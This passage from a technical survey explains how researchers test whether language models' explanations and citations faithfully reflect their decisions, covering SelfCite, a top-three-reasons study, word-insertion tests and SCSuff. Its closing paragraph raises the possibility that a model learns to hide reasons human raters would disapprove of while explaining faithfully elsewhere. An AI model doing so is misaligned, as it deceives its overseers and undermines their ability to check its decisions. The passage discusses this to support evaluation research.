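The counting method allows another explanation, that asking for English merely made a model less likely to change its answer when it received masked text. Comprehensiveness would then fall and sufficiency would rise for any passages, even random ones. Testing random passages of the same length under both instructions could separate this effect from a change in the evidence, but the main results don't include any random passages. The masks may also have affected the scores, since Basu and Chakraborty found that the effect of the removal operator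 varies between language models.

One of the paper's cases shows that the amount of cited text matters too. The premise is that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and went out, and the hypothesis is that she used the umbrella because of the rain. When Qwen gave its explanation in Hindi, it cited both "it was raining" and "took an umbrella", and masking them changed the label. When it gave its explanation in English, it cited only the rain, and masking that left the label unchanged. The English test removed less evidence, so part of the lower score comes from a shorter rationale. Leaving out the umbrella was still an omission if the model relied on it, and masking only the umbrella could show whether it did.

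### Rewarding citations that pass the tests

When a model answers a question from a long document, its citations are a form of rationale. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency to improve them. For a statement $r$, a context $C$ and a set of cited sentences $E$, they calculate

$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E),$$

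$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C).$$

Higher is better for both, and the reward is their sum:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

In the running example, "brilliant wonderful" has a reward of 1.10 + .05 = 1.15. Adding "cast" raises the reward to 1.87, because only "slow" remains outside the rationale. Citing more text therefore raises the reward, unless the extra text is evidence against the statement.

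Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways. In the first, a model generated ten sets of citations for each statement, and the program kept the set with the highest reward. On average, fewer than five of the ten sets were different. To limit length, the program excluded sets of more than 384 tokens unless they consisted of a single sentence. In the second, they trained the model to prefer responses with the selected citations over its original responses. The selected citations were usually longer, so the model could have learned simply to cite more. To prevent this, they added random nearby sentences to the original citations when these were shorter.

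On five sets of long-document tasks, the average citation F1 score rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection alone, and to 79.1 when the trained model also used selection. The average citation grew from 84 to 95 tokens. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement, so the final measure was independent of the reward.

This result shows that the citations became more useful for checking an answer. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a sentence can support a statement that the model would have produced from its training alone. The drop would then be small, but a large hold could still give the citation a good total score. Chuang and colleagues also leave earlier statements in the prompt when they remove a cited sentence. If an earlier statement repeats the information in that sentence, the later statement may stay probable even though it originally depended on the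 sentence.

These measurements take a lot of computation on long contexts, so the shortcuts for leave-one-out are important here. MExGen, a method from Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), adapts LIME and SHAP to score parts of a long context by their influence on generated text.

### Asking a model for its top three reasons

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested whether recent models can name the factors that influence their own decisions. The researchers, who work at the bank BNY, used eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models on two artificial tasks:

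- Recommending one of 13 financial advisors to a client described by 18 features, such as age, financial goals and net worth. There were 100 clients.
- Rating the risk of a user's prompt from 1 to 5. Each of the 100 prompts combined a harmless request with three or four passages from eight risk categories, such as a request for illegal advice or an attempt to get round safety rules (a jailbreak).

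In both tasks, the model also had to rank the three most influential factors, choosing from a fixed list of names. In an earlier comparison of 13 prompt formats, answers were much more repeatable with a fixed list than with free wording.

The researchers then scored each factor. A factor's necessity score is the share of three runs in which the decision changes when only that factor is altered. To alter a factor, they replaced its value with a very different one in the advisor task and deleted the passage in the risk task. The sufficiency score is the share of three runs in which the decision stays the same when the factor is kept and the others are removed. They always kept the list of advisors or the harmless request in place.

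The table shows how well the models' rankings matched these scores. An omission means that a factor outside the top three scored higher than at least one factor in it.

| | Advisor task | Risk task |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with necessity | .349 | .431 |
| Rank correlation with sufficiency | .354 | .580 |
| Omissions by necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Omissions by sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

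The correlations are better than the 0 expected from a random order, but too low for a reader to rely on the order of the reasons. The advisor task's omission rates are better than they look. If all 18 scores were different, three randomly chosen factors would be the top three only once in 816 attempts, so having no omissions in about 42 per cent of lists is far above chance. Ties raise the rate expected by chance, because a tied factor doesn't count as an omission.

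Models also had different opportunities to fail in the two tasks. A risk prompt contained at most four relevant passages, so a model that named three of them could omit only one, or none if the prompt contained just three. The lower rates in the risk task therefore don't show that explanations were more faithful there.

GPT-5.4 made fewer omissions, as measured by sufficiency, when it reasoned more before answering. In the advisor task, the omission rate fell from 76 per cent without reasoning to 60, 48 and 40 per cent at low, medium and high effort. The order of the three factors did not improve as steadily. Its correlation with necessity rose from .194 to .452 at medium effort and then fell to .353. Choosing the right factors and putting them in the right order seem to be separate abilities. Results for the Claude models also suggest this. In the advisor task, Opus 4.6 left out stronger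 factors less often than Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5's order agreed better with the scores.

The necessity score is a leave-one-out test based on whether the answer changes, so it has the same problem with redundancy. If a client's net worth and investible assets both point to the same advisor, both may score 0, and a model that correctly cited them would appear to be wrong. The study compares sets of two or three factors by averaging their separate scores. A comprehensiveness test would have changed all three cited factors at once.

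Some decision changes reflect wording alone. When Pawar and colleagues replaced a risky passage with another in the same category, the rating still changed about 31 per cent of the time, whether the model had ranked the category first, second or third. Replacing the top-ranked passage with a very different one changed the rating 71 per cent of the time. So a good part of a necessity score in this task can come from sensitivity to phrasing rather than dependence on the named category.

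### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

A free-text explanation can't be cut out of the input, but an evaluator can change the input and check whether the explanation reflects the change. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models this way in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into texts from three datasets, kept the most natural 5 per cent of the results, and looked for the inserted word in the new explanation.

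In one case, a man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and a Qwen model has to judge whether the man is outdoors. It gives a 99.8 per cent probability that the text leaves this open. When "greyish" is added before "building", the model gives a 93.8 per cent probability that he is outdoors. Its new explanation, that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, is sensible but omits "greyish", the word that changed the answer.

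The original version of this test, the counterfactual test, reports the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention. A model can score 100 per cent by repeating the whole input in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues see the same weakness in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, where Madsen, Chandar and Reddy ask a model which words were important and then check whether its answer stays the same without them. Their test doesn't limit how many words the model can name, so the model could list them all.

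A correlation between influence and mentions avoids this, because a model must mention influential words more often than others to score above 0. The simplest version, which Siegel and colleagues call phi-CCT, needs no probabilities. Let $h$ be the share of influential insertions mentioned, $f$ the share of the others mentioned, and $k$ the number of influential insertions divided by the number of others. Then

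$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(h-f)}{\sqrt{(hk+f)\,\big((1-h)k+1-f\big)}}.$$

This score depends heavily on how many insertions have an effect. The table compares two invented styles of explanation.

| Style | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | $\phi$ if 50% are influential | $\phi$ if 1.4% are influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 50% | 10% | .44 | .15 |
| Wordy | 90% | 50% | .44 | .09 |

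When influential insertions are rare, the correlation falls mainly when explanations mention irrelevant words, so brief explanations score better. For example, only 1.4 per cent of the insertions in one dataset changed a large Qwen model's prediction, and the model scored higher when told to be concise.

To remove this dependence, Siegel and colleagues ask the same model for explanations of different lengths and plot $h$ against $f$ for each. The F-AUROC score is the area under the outer boundary of these points. It is .5 if the mentions carry no information about influence and 1 if they perfectly separate influential words from the rest. A model that can write in both invented styles scores .78, and one that always repeats its input scores .5.

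Larger models scored higher within each family, and faithfulness rose with accuracy on all the measures. But the tests cover a narrow part of what an explanation can say. They insert adjectives and adverbs, and they count any mention of the inserted word, even if the explanation doesn't present it as a reason. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) makes a broader comparison, between the concepts in the input that affect an answer and the concepts the explanation mentions.

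An insertion also has to affect the answer for a test to be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* notes that frontier models resist planted biases, so tests that rely on such biases don't scale to those models. The paper instead measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour, and finds that it does.

### When is a written explanation sufficient?

For highlighted words, a sufficiency test measures the model's output when the input is those words alone, which is only one of many texts that contain them. An explanation such as "the review mentions the cast" also fits many reviews, so a test of its sufficiency has to consider the model's output on the others.

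Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which alternative reviews are used to test it. Eight rows of the example table contain "cast". If the alternatives are the six that also contain a word of praise, the classifier labels all of them positive, and the explanation seems sufficient. If half the alternatives are "cast slow" and "cast", the classifier labels that half negative, and the same explanation is insufficient. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) prove in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* that whenever a model's output can vary among inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another.

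Evaluators therefore have to choose a distribution. Nguyen and colleagues let the model supply it:

1. Give the model the task and the original input, and record its output distribution.
2. Ask the model for an explanation.
3. Give the model the explanation and ask it to write alternative inputs that fit.
4. Run the original task on each alternative.
5. Compare the output distributions for the alternatives with the original one.

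The resulting score, SCSuff (self-consistent sufficiency), is an information-theoretic measure of how well the outputs agree. An explanation scores well if the model behaves the same way on the inputs it generates from that explanation. Suppose the explanation of the four-word review is "the reviewer liked the film" and the model writes "superb acting" and "a delight from start to finish" as alternatives. If it classifies both as positive with similar confidence, the explanation is sufficient. If the explanation is "the review mentions the cast" and the alternatives include "a wooden cast", the outputs will probably differ.

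Nguyen and colleagues consider this a favourable test because the model chooses the alternatives, but they still found that explanations were generally insufficient. The scores agreed with those from tests that plant a specific bias, in cases where both could be used. The scores were only weakly correlated with model size, accuracy or output uncertainty. An earlier version of the paper, *Sufficiency is Relative*, had called them uncorrelated with size and accuracy.

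This is compatible with the clear benefit of scale that Siegel and colleagues found, because an explanation can improve on one test without improving on the other. A larger model may be more likely to mention the inserted word "exultantly" and still leave out other information that determined its answer. Explanations can also help an observer predict a model's behaviour, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found, without containing enough information to make the prediction certain.

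A low SCSuff score may mean that the explanation omits something important or that the model is bad at writing inputs that fit the explanation. An explanation that repeats the entire input would score high because it leaves almost no room for alternatives. Highlighting every word creates the same problem, so Yu and colleagues added compactness to their conditions for highlighted words. "The reviewer liked the film" could also score high, even though it adds little to the verdict. Detecting this requires checking whether the explanation includes anything more specific than the answer.

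### Claims about reasoning that these tests can't support

All of these tests measure how the output changes when the input is changed, so none of them can identify the computation in between. A program that stores the 16 rows of the example table and looks up the answer would get the same scores on all four tests as a neural network that weighs praise against criticism and returns the same probabilities. A claim such as "the model first identified the praise and then discounted the complaint" therefore needs evidence from inside the model.

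The tests also don't establish that written reasoning helped produce the answer. Siegel and colleagues distinguish between an explanation that accurately describes a decision and one that the decision depends on. An explanation written after the answer can be accurate, but it can't have caused the answer. To find out whether reasoning written before the answer affected it, an evaluator has to alter the reasoning itself, as in the test that replaces it with dots.

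A test of chosen factors also cannot detect the influence of factors nobody changed. In the advisor task, models could name only features of the client. If the order of the advisors in the prompt influenced a recommendation, neither the explanation nor the scores for those 18 features would show it.

Good results on ordinary tasks also don't show that a model would disclose reasons people would object to. Siegel and colleagues used commonsense questions, where an accurate model's real reasons rarely conflict with ones that sound acceptable. They warn that a model could learn to explain itself faithfully except where human raters would disapprove of its reasons. To test for this, an evaluator needs tasks where the best answer depends on information the model has been told to ignore.
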